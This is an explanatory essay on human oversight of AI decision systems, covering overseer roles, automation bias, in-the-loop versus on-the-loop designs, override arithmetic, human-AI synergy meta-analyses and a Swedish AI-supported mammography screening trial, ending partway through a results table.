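# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions: the human as team member, safety backstop or challenger

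## What is human oversight of an AI decision, and what is it for?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system while it is in use and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. An organisation assigns this work to a person, the overseer, who may also be the system's ordinary user. Hospitals, employers and air traffic control centres use systems whose output affects people's health, income or safety. Some laws, most prominently the European Union's AI Act, require oversight for such uses. The problem predates AI, and engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying how people supervise aircraft, nuclear plants and factories.

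When a patient has a head scan, an AI tool may analyse the image, mark suspect regions and give a probability that there is bleeding inside the skull. It may also move the scan up the queue. A radiologist then looks at the image, corrects the report where necessary and signs it. Her job is still to find any bleeding, but she must now also notice when the tool is wrong. To do that, she has to know how it fails, for instance on images blurred by the patient's movement or on patients who have recently had surgery. She is also accountable if the report misleads the surgeons. An overseer in her position might work with the tool as a team member, act as a safety backstop, or challenge the tool by trying to prove it wrong.

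### The parts of the work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law agreed on. It describes oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

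"Deliberate" means somebody has given the overseer the job, trained her for it and made it part of how the organisation works. A radiologist who happens to spot an AI tool's mistake has done something useful, but the hospital cannot count on that happening again.

Oversight is often shared among several people. The radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior colleague audits them, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time. Each can notice different problems. For example, nobody can tell from a single scan that the tool does worse for one group of patients. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them.

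Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The overseer collects cues until they justify acting, so the cues must reach her in time, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior, or having the system retrained. To do any of these, she must understand enough to see that it is needed and have enough control to do it.

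The last element, effectiveness, matters most. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a hospital cannot show that its oversight works by counting signatures. The definition includes the word "sufficient", but how much less harm is enough remains a value judgement.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before.

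In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, if an AI tool cannot process a blurred image, the radiologist reads it unaided. She needs to understand the situation well enough to take control safely.

Error detection is harder for her because the tool returns a confident answer with no sign of trouble. She has to recognize that the answer is wrong and decide whether to override it, either by rejecting it or by replacing it with her own. Her success depends on how visible the error is, how skilled she is, and whether the interventions available to her would help.

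Synergy requires the radiologist to correct enough of the tool's wrong outputs, and leave enough of its right ones alone, that the two together do better than either would separately. In an invented example, the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The radiologist corrects 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, but also changes 38 of the 950 correct readings, a false override rate of 4%. That leaves 20 of the original errors and adds 38 new ones, for a total of 58, compared with the tool's 50. Had she wrongly changed only 19, the total would have been 39, fewer than the tool made alone. A good catch rate is therefore little evidence of synergy unless the false override rate is also known. Error totals can mislead too, because a missed bleed usually does more damage than an unnecessary second scan, so 58 mild errors may be better than 50 that include many missed bleeds.

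### In the loop and on the loop

Policies usually describe the person's position with the metaphor of a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that describing a human as in, on or next to a loop tells the reader little about who controls what.

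In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the loop metaphor with a causal test of whether a decision would still be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and every decision needs her contribution. If it would, but she could prevent, change or reverse it, she is on the loop. If it would and she could do none of these, she is only an observer.

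The test separates two arrangements that look almost alike on a screen. Under an approval requirement, the system proposes an action and waits for the person's consent. Under a veto window, the system announces an action and carries it out when the time runs out, unless the person objects. An influential scale of automation levels puts these on neighbouring steps, with the second only slightly more automated than the first. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, between a gate and a switch.

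Requiring approval and allowing a veto have different effects when the person is absent or overloaded. Suppose the hospital's tool drafts reports and the radiologist is called to an emergency. If the reports need her approval, they pile up and patients wait. If they go out after ten minutes unless she stops them, patients get reports that nobody has checked. Both arrangements can also fail if she is inattentive, because she may approve every report or never stop one.

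One person can be both in the loop and on the loop. A radiologist who must sign each report is in the loop for the reports. If an AI tool reorders her queue by itself and she can move a scan back, she is on the loop for the queue.

Baum and Laux also conclude that oversight in the strict sense is always a form of being on the loop. A person whose click the process needs is, to that extent, part of it. She becomes an overseer only if somebody has prepared her to monitor the process and she can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Baum and Laux accept that the same person may do both jobs, but they warn that running a process can make her lose the distance she needs to judge it. The drawback of this strict definition is that it separates two roles that a radiologist hardly experiences as separate when she reads a scan, disagrees with the tool and rewrites the report. Its advantage is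 that a signature doesn't count as oversight merely because it is compulsory.

### Before, during and after

For people on the loop, Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which an intervention can take hold.

During operation, the overseer can stop or change a particular output before it takes effect. This is called synchronous oversight, even if the check comes hours later, as long as the output has not yet had any consequences.

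After the system has run, she reviews logs or samples and changes how it will behave in future. A monthly audit may reveal that the tool misses a certain kind of bleed, and the hospital can then adjust it or withdraw it. That helps future patients, but not those whose bleeds the tool has already missed.

People can also set limits on a system in advance. A hospital committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, which prevents some errors. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct but whose sensitivity a person can set beforehand. Setting limits counts as oversight, and not just design, when people can watch the system at work and revise the limits. The weakness of this method is that it protects only against failures that somebody foresaw.

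Who can make these changes depends partly on how EU law divides the work between two roles, the provider and the deployer. Under the AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the company that sells the scanning tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built a tool for its own wards under its own name would be both. The radiologist can override a report and her hospital can stop using the tool, but retraining it will often require the company's help. The Act gives providers and deployers separate oversight duties.

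### Five reasons to want a person there

In Gaube and colleagues' definition, human oversight has one aim, which is to reduce risk. People who call for human control often have a different aim, or several at once, and an arrangement that serves one aim may be useless for another. Five aims recur in the debate.

The first purpose of oversight is safety and precision, so the person is there to prevent mistakes. She should then be placed wherever the evidence shows that results are best, which may be far from the individual decision.

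Another purpose of human oversight is to provide responsibility and accountability. Someone must answer for the outcome, or at least be able to find out why it happened. Software may help explain it, but nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible, so the responsibility must rest with a person.

A third aim concerns morality and dignity. Many people think a human should decide whether to kill someone in war or end a patient's treatment, even if a machine would make fewer errors.

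Democratic engagement and consent focus on the people the decision affects, who may want to understand it, agree to it or contest it.

The last aim is institutional stability. A visible human can sustain public trust in a hospital or a government office, and the appearance of control may be enough for this purpose. On *The Human Interface*, an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux cited studies in which people trusted an AI system more after hearing that a human was in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee the system effectively.

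Two of these aims can require very different kinds of oversight. Suppose a parole board uses a score that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. If the aim is precision, the board might employ a statistician to compare thousands of scores with what later happened and correct the model where it errs. She doesn't need to meet any prisoners, and the model can be too complicated for a layman to follow. If the aim is consent and contestation, the prisoner needs reasons he can understand and a hearing before someone who can change the result. The hearing may reveal that his file contains another man's conviction, which the statistician would never have noticed. But it is unlikely to show that the scores are too high for a whole group of prisoners, which her comparisons are a good way to detect.

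The law gives human oversight a narrower purpose than public debate does. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed risk reduction, trustworthiness, autonomy and accountability among the possible objectives of oversight. She noted that the AI Act's requirement addresses only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

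### Automation bias

All of these arrangements rely on a person whose judgement the system's output may already have influenced. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission, as when a tool marks a harmless shadow as a bleed and the radiologist reports a bleed. The second is an error of omission, as when the tool fails to mark a bleed and the radiologist overlooks it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly show this bias most strongly when the machine classifies a case as normal.

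*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that measured both errors. The researchers asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines in nine invented cases, each containing one prescribing error. In some cases the students had no warning software. In others the software correctly flagged the error, and in the rest it missed the error and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. Without software, students overlooked the error in 49.1% of cases. Correct warnings cut this to 8.3%, and faulty software raised it to 77.8%. The false alarms also led students to withhold a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases, against 7.4% without software. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and a drug reference was available on the screen.

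These effects are large, though the participants were students and the software gave simple alerts. The faulty software missed the real error and sounded a false alarm in the same case, so the false alarm may have drawn participants' attention away from the error.

A high error rate alone does not prove automation bias, since people also make mistakes without machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure, which is to record the person's own judgement first, then show the system's output and count how often the person changes a right answer to a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in decisions that people make with AI, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

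## What are the three roles, and how do they differ?

A person who oversees an AI system can be a cooperative team member, a safety backstop or an adversarial challenger. A cooperative team member and the system both contribute to the same decision. A safety backstop lets the system act by default and steps in when it fails or reaches its limits. An adversarial challenger looks for reasons why the system is wrong and can force an answer or a change. This division is a convenient way to sort the literature on oversight, which has no agreed taxonomy. The roles differ in five respects.

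| | Cooperative team member | Safety backstop | Adversarial challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she assumes about the system | It is useful but fallible, and has strengths that she lacks | It usually works and will sometimes fail | It may be wrong in this case, and others must show that it is right |
| When she acts | Throughout, on every shared decision | Rarely, when an alarm, a known limit or her own observation calls for it | When there is an output to dispute, or in tests before launch |
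| How independent her judgement must be | Partly: she may reason with the output but must add something of her own | Enough to recognise a failure that the system does not report | Very: she needs evidence and reasoning from outside the system |
| What counts as success | The joint decision is better than either would reach alone | She stops harm in time and rarely interrupts without need | Real errors come to light and somebody corrects them, while sound decisions stand |
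| How the role typically fails | She drifts into agreement, or overrides the system when it is right | She notices too late, or no longer knows how to take over | She objects to everything, or finds an error and nobody has to respond |

The assumptions guide how a person works and need not match what she believes. A challenger may privately think the system is excellent and still do her job well, just as a defence lawyer may think her client is guilty and still defend him well. A team member who treated every output as suspect would end up redoing all the work herself.

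A team member is normally in the loop, and a backstop is normally on the loop. A challenger can be in or on the loop, or can work outside daily operation, for instance by attacking a system before launch to find its weaknesses.

Success is hardest to see when the human is a safety backstop. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux described overseers as sometimes "the last line of defense" in managing risk, and someone in that role may go months without needing to intervene. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches the system and rightly leaves it alone changes none of its outputs but still does something valuable, because she would have stopped a bad one. An onlooker, however, may be unable to tell her from someone who has stopped paying attention.

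*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight arrangements often fail for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that the law should avoid making her a scapegoat. For example, even an alert safety backstop cannot intervene in time if the alarm sounds too late.

### One welfare application in three roles

A hypothetical welfare office uses an AI system to score applications for help with rent. The system draws on the application form and tax and payroll records to estimate how likely the applicant is to qualify. One applicant is a cleaner whose hours vary from week to week. His latest month was unusually busy, but the system treats that month's earnings as typical and gives him a low score. His income over the whole year, however, is low enough to qualify.

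If the caseworker is a cooperative team member, she sees the applicant's form, his payslips, the score and the factors that lowered it. No decision goes out until she makes one. The system can compare payroll records far faster than she can, but she knows that cleaners' hours vary, and she can telephone him. She asks for earlier payslips, sees that the busy month was an exception and approves the application. She can decide against the score in any case she handles, but she cannot change how the system calculates it. The danger is that, when she is short of time, she may treat a low score as reason enough to refuse.

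When the human is a safety backstop, the system approves and refuses applications by itself, and the letters go out overnight. A supervisor watches a screen that shows totals, error messages and the applications that the system could not score. She may hold back a batch of letters, reverse a decision before it takes effect, pass cases to a caseworker or switch the system off. She would probably notice if refusals rose sharply after a software update, but she would probably miss the cleaner's file, which produced a clear score and no error message.

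A reviewer acting as an adversarial challenger tries to show that the refusal is wrong. She sees the score, the data behind it and the rule for estimating income, and she can ask the cleaner for evidence that the system never had. She recalculates his income over twelve months and objects. The office must then defend the refusal or decide again, and the refusal has no effect in the meantime. She does not award the money herself, so she never has to defend a decision of her own. She can also look beyond the cleaner's case, because the same rule may have harmed every applicant with irregular hours. But if she works only on appeals, she will miss the people who never appeal and those the system wrongly approved.

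Each of these people needs different information. The supervisor's screen shows a table of totals, which would be nearly useless to the reviewer, who has to argue about one man's income.

In many fraud cases at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, nobody filled any of these roles. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the agency relied on software called MIDAS, which flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and charged them with fraud. If they did not reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the alleged frauds were still mistaken. That is a very high rate for decisions a person has looked at, though the gap between the two rates does not measure what the reviewers achieved, since they may have received different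 kinds of case. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud, which leaves open whether that person will investigate each case, watch for breakdowns or argue the claimant's side.

### Independent and machine-shaped judgement

Baum and Laux propose a test for how far a person's judgement is her own. Her judgement is independent if she could in principle have reached it by other means, with the system only adding information. They call this complementary intelligence. If she could not have formed a judgement with that content without the system, it is machine-shaped, and they call the arrangement hybrid intelligence. They regard the difference as a matter of degree.

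People in the loop differ in whether they can judge independently of the machine. A judge who receives a risk score before sentencing can weigh it against the case file, the law and her own impression of the defendant, and she could have reached the same sentence without it. A surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display that marks tissue types and risk zones in her view is also in the loop, but without the display she could not perceive those boundaries or make the same judgement.

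Someone who only monitors a system can also gradually adopt its way of judging. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she sees danger the way the system's models represent it, even when she overrides an alert. Similarly, after years of seeing low scores for irregular earnings, the welfare supervisor might come to regard such earnings as a warning sign herself. The cleaner's refusal would then seem reasonable to her, and her agreement would be poor evidence that it was right.

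A team member can often think this way without much risk, and for the surgeon it is the purpose of the display. It is riskier for a backstop, because a failure she has learned to regard as normal will not alarm her. It nearly disqualifies a challenger, because she would be looking for errors with the same assumptions that produced them.

A weakness of the test is that it measures what the person could have concluded without the system, so a caseworker who can read payslips but copies the score instead may still pass. An office that wants independent judgement also has to find out what she does in practice.

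### Why one person can hardly fill two roles at once

Suppose the welfare office saves money by asking its caseworker to be the backstop and the challenger too. While she reads the cleaner's payslips, nobody is watching the screen for a sudden rise in refusals. To get through the day's files, she has to take much of the system's output on trust, which a challenger must not do. And if she has already refused the cleaner because of his score, she would have to challenge her own work to contest that refusal.

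Baum and Laux analyse a narrower version of this conflict, in which the same person approves a system's decisions and is also supposed to correct the system. Approving decisions keeps her engaged and familiar with the work, but it can create a conflict of interest and expose her to automation bias.

Baum and Laux accept that an organisation sometimes has no other plausible overseer. In that case they recommend adding people at other levels, so that someone more distant can look for patterns across many decisions or check that the organisation follows the law. They also recommend designing the system to reveal disagreement by comparing the person's decisions with an independent benchmark. In the welfare office, a colleague might decide a sample of applications without seeing the scores. If she approved many that the caseworker had refused, the office would know something needed attention.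 Baum and Laux do not claim that these measures remove the tension.

Crootof and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that humans in the loop often fill several roles at once. But by roles they mostly mean reasons for wanting a person there, and one person can serve several of these. For example, a judge can correct a score, explain the sentence and take responsibility for it. It is much harder to rely on an output and look for faults in it at the same time, because these are activities rather than reasons.

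People can still switch between roles. A caseworker might decide applications on Monday and challenge a colleague's refusals on Tuesday. The argument against combining roles is strongest when one person would hold them in the same decision. Even then, it rests mainly on reasoning about what each role demands, because Baum and Laux offer a conceptual analysis, not an experiment.

### Other ways to divide the work

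Some authors have proposed different sets of three roles. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) classifies the roles of the AI system, which can work autonomously, assist a person or challenge that person with critical counterarguments. Crootof and colleagues cite an article by Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, in which the human who helps to select targets is an essential operator, a moral agent and a fail-safe, or backstop. Scharre argued that automated assistants could free operators to concentrate on being moral agents and fail-safes, so he evidently expected one person to fill both roles.

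Military researchers call the backstop role supervision and the team member role teaming. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare the two for foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets and adapt to many tasks. A supervisor has what they call negative control, because she corrects the system when something goes wrong. Teaming gives her positive control, because she contributes to the system's behaviour throughout, and tasks can pass between her and the machine as conditions change. Teaming requires a shared picture of the task and of each other's limits, and both must be able to communicate malfunctions and doubts.

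Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision becomes less adequate as systems become more capable. If a system can respond in countless ways, its supervisor hardly knows what normal behaviour looks like, let alone a fault. This is a good reason to doubt that a human backstop will cope, but it does not show that teaming keeps people in control. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming concentrates on performance and that human control is not central to it.

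A choice between supervision and teaming also leaves out the challenger. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, include this role by separating control from oversight. They define control as operational measures, before or during use, that prevent failures, and oversight as governance and review after the event. They also count appeals to a human reviewer and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system before launch) as oversight. They criticise Tsamados and colleagues for drawing no lessons about oversight in this sense, although people often cannot supervise a system in real time. Their vocabulary is awkward because most writers use "human oversight" to mean monitoring a running system. But they add that spotting a fault in advance prevents harm only if somebody has the control to act on it, a condition that applies to every challenger.

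Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), objects to treating oversight as one generic thing. He distinguishes legal regimes that require a person as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply chain input. They differ in how the person relates to the organisation that controls the automation, and therefore in how much agency she has and who is accountable. In the welfare office, the caseworker who signs a refusal resembles a final decision-maker, and the supervisor resembles a system operator. People a software supplier hired to check scores before delivery might count as supply chain inputs. His objection also applies to dividing overseers into team members, backstops and challengers. A senior civil servant and a contractor paid per file could both be challengers, but the contractor would have more to lose by annoying the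 office.

The three roles also leave open why a person should be involved. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policies on AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on phrases such as "meaningful human control", although people can exert control in various ways. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she wants policies to specify why people are involved (the purpose), how they are involved (the type) and what exactly the policy governs (the target). Team member, backstop and challenger are types of involvement.

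### Nine reasons for a human, and a warning

Crootof and colleagues describe the purposes of oversight in the most detail, listing nine roles that lawmakers may want a human in the loop to play. In a corrective role, the person fixes factual errors, counters bias or adapts an output to the circumstances, as when a doctor changes a recommended treatment because she knows her patient refuses blood transfusions. In a resilience role, the person acts as a backstop, taking over or stopping the system in an emergency.

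Some of the roles serve to give reasons, respect dignity and keep someone accountable. A person in an interface role helps users deal with the system, as a customer service agent does. A person in a friction role is useful because they are slow. For example, a regulator could slow down high-frequency trading by requiring human approval for each trade. "Warm body" roles preserve jobs, and stand-in roles show that somebody has done something about automation, whether or not it helps.

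These purposes call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb the blame, needs neither. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated truck with a human at the wheel. The driver may be there to correct the software, to keep a job or to take responsibility for a crash. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers, or at least the designers, to state which.

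They also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering formula about what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a flexible person to an inflexible algorithm and expect the strengths of both. But the combination can have the weaknesses of both, such as when the machine works too fast for a slower person to make an informed decision. A welfare office would fall into this trap if it hired a reviewer but left the overnight letters, the screens and the daily targets unchanged. Crootof and colleagues therefore urge regulators to govern the whole arrangement, including the interface, the training and the organisation around the person.

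One of their examples is the American destroyer USS John McCain. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so in 2017 the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong station. The ship turned unexpectedly and collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died.

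## Does a person working with an AI decide better than either alone?

An overseer who can override an AI system improves its decisions only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose the system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and she has a catch rate of c and a false override rate of f. Out of N decisions, she corrects c × e × N errors and adds f × (1 − e) × N. The total falls only if

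c × e > f × (1 − e)

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions and an overseer with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. All the numbers are invented.

| System's error rate | Errors before she acts | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors afterwards | False override rate at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 | 2.1% |
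| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 206 | 0.04% |

When the AI's error rate is 5%, the reviewer removes a net ten errors from 10,000 cases. When it is 1%, the same reviewer, with the same skill, more than doubles the number of errors, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she can wrongly override. The more accurate the AI is, the higher her catch rate must be relative to her false override rate for her to reduce errors. It must be more than 19 times as high when the AI's error rate is 5%, and more than 99 times as high when it is 1%.

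In practice, c and f would probably change with the system. An overseer who knows that a system is very good may override it less, which lowers both rates. A better system may also make errors that are harder to spot, which lowers only the catch rate.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error she corrects would have done k times as much harm as each error she adds, her overrides help when k × c × e exceeds f × (1 − e). For the system with a 1% error rate, k would have to be more than about five for her overrides to help.

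It also matters who suffers from the added errors. Suppose a caseworker in the welfare office makes most of her 190 mistaken changes to applications from people with foreign names. The total number of errors still falls by ten, but these applicants now fare worse than they did under the system alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases, citing Green and Chen (2019) among others.

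### What the experiments found

The override condition compares the pair with the system alone. Synergy requires the pair to beat both the system alone and the person alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" for a pair that merely beats the person alone.

With a good system, it is easy to achieve augmentation, where a person decides better with the AI than alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that she can do this by always copying an AI that is more accurate than she is. But then it is unclear why she is involved, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

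Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer with the power to override would.

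The result depended on the task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as most overseers do, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.27. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better, with an effect size of 0.19. This gain is based on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can do well, while the person supplies the idea.

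Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, illustrate the difference. Participants saw an AI's prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case. Both tasks below used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

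| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made (63%). In the review task, they added more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

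Arithmetic supports part of this. A review is either fake or genuine, so when a person and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the one with higher overall accuracy is right more often. A person who always kept her own answer would score 55% on the reviews, the same as she would alone. She can beat the AI only by picking out the disagreements in which she is right, which is hard for someone who does little better than chance.

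Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the effect sizes could be used for the second comparison, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

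The similar result is some evidence that the problem is not limited to older, simpler systems. But the same three researchers produced both analyses, so this is not an independent replication. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In both analyses the results varied greatly between experiments, so an average is of little use for predicting what will happen in a particular hospital or welfare office. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the earlier analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. These findings don't justify assuming either that people always make a good system worse or that they improve it.

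### Do the experiments underrate people?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the poor average result reflects how researchers designed their experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

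Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Synergy was higher in those conditions by an estimated 0.34, but the plausible range ran from just below zero to 0.69. None of the studies tested the effect of this feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so synergy may have been higher for other reasons.

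Berger and colleagues also note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgements from a person and an AI, so people evidently have something to add. Synergy seems harder to achieve when people must decide for themselves how much weight to give the AI's answer, although deciding before they see it may help.

Their objection is a good reason not to assume that the average applies everywhere. It is less reassuring about oversight in practice, because many overseers get no better feedback than the participants did. A caseworker who wrongly refuses an application may never hear of the mistake if the applicant doesn't appeal. A radiologist who overlooks a small cancer may learn about it two years later, if at all. An employer who wants the gains that Berger and colleagues describe would have to collect the outcomes and show them to the overseers.

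### Why the system's reasons often fail to help

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations of the AI's answers nor statements of its confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together, although giving overseers such explanations is a common proposal.

The override condition suggests why. An explanation helps only if it raises the catch rate relative to the false override rate. But a plausible explanation can make every output more convincing, whether right or wrong. The person then makes fewer false overrides but also catches fewer errors, because she trusts the AI more without getting better at telling when it is wrong.

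Suppose the welfare system rejects the cleaner's claim for "insufficient evidence of need". The caseworker can't check that reason against anything, and it sounds like something a careful colleague would write. If the explanation is instead that the system treated last month's earnings as typical of the year, she can compare that month with his earlier payslips and see the mistake. The second explanation works because it refers to a fact she can verify and she knows how cleaners are paid.

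People can also learn how useful an explanation is by seeing how cases turn out. Among studies that provided explanations, Berger and colleagues found a loss of 0.31 when participants received no feedback and a gain of 0.30 when they did, though the gain is estimated from only 24 effect sizes and could be zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A sensible interpretation is that the explanation gives people something to look for, and they learn from the outcome whether it mattered. For example, a caseworker who repeatedly sees refusals based on one month's earnings overturned will learn to distrust such refusals.

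*AutoAnalysis* seems more favourable to explanations, since it found that people improved more over working alone when the AI provided one. But people could achieve this gain, known as augmentation, by more often following an AI that is better than they are. It is therefore weak evidence that explanations help an overseer, whose job is to notice when the system is wrong.

### Dividing the cases

An organisation can divide the cases between the person and the AI instead of asking the person to review everything. In another invented example, the welfare office has 8,000 applicants with regular earnings and 2,000 with irregular ones. The system makes better decisions about the first group, and the caseworker makes better decisions about the second.

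| | Errors on 8,000 regular cases | Errors on 2,000 irregular cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 80 (1%) | 420 (21%) | 500 |
| Caseworker decides everything | 320 (4%) | 160 (8%) | 480 |
| System takes regular cases, caseworker irregular ones | 80 | 160 | 240 |

The division halves the number of errors, and the caseworker reads 2,000 files instead of 10,000. In the first example, she reviewed all 10,000 decisions of an equally accurate system, and 490 errors remained. She does better here because the office has identified a kind of case in which the system is often wrong, so she no longer has to pick out its mistakes one at a time.

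This only works if the office can sort the cases beforehand and knows how often the system and the caseworker each make mistakes on each kind of case. If the system referred only the cases it was unsure of, it would miss the cleaner's, because his score came with no warning. Sorting by whether earnings vary would send his case to the caseworker. Somebody also has to check a sample of the cases the system decides, since the caseworker no longer sees them. Handling only difficult cases may affect her skill in ways that are hard to predict.

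Few researchers have tested assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three such experiments in the 2024 analysis. Together these showed a gain of 0.22, but the estimate was so uncertain that a substantial loss was also possible. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

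The best division of work between a person and an AI may not follow a simple scale from easy to hard cases. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* cites Dai and Singh (2023), who studied how clinics should use AI for patients at different levels of risk. They concluded that AI works best as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients, where it prevents unnecessary treatment, and as a second opinion after a specialist for high-risk patients, where it prevents missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, whose cases were the most uncertain, they found it better not to use AI.

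### A trial in Swedish breast screening

The most impressive results for people working with AI come from medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes AI-supported reading in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so a person looked at every examination.

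The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks and then switched them on. They had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made the final decision in every case.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports which cancers the screening missed, based on two years of follow-up with the women.

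| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
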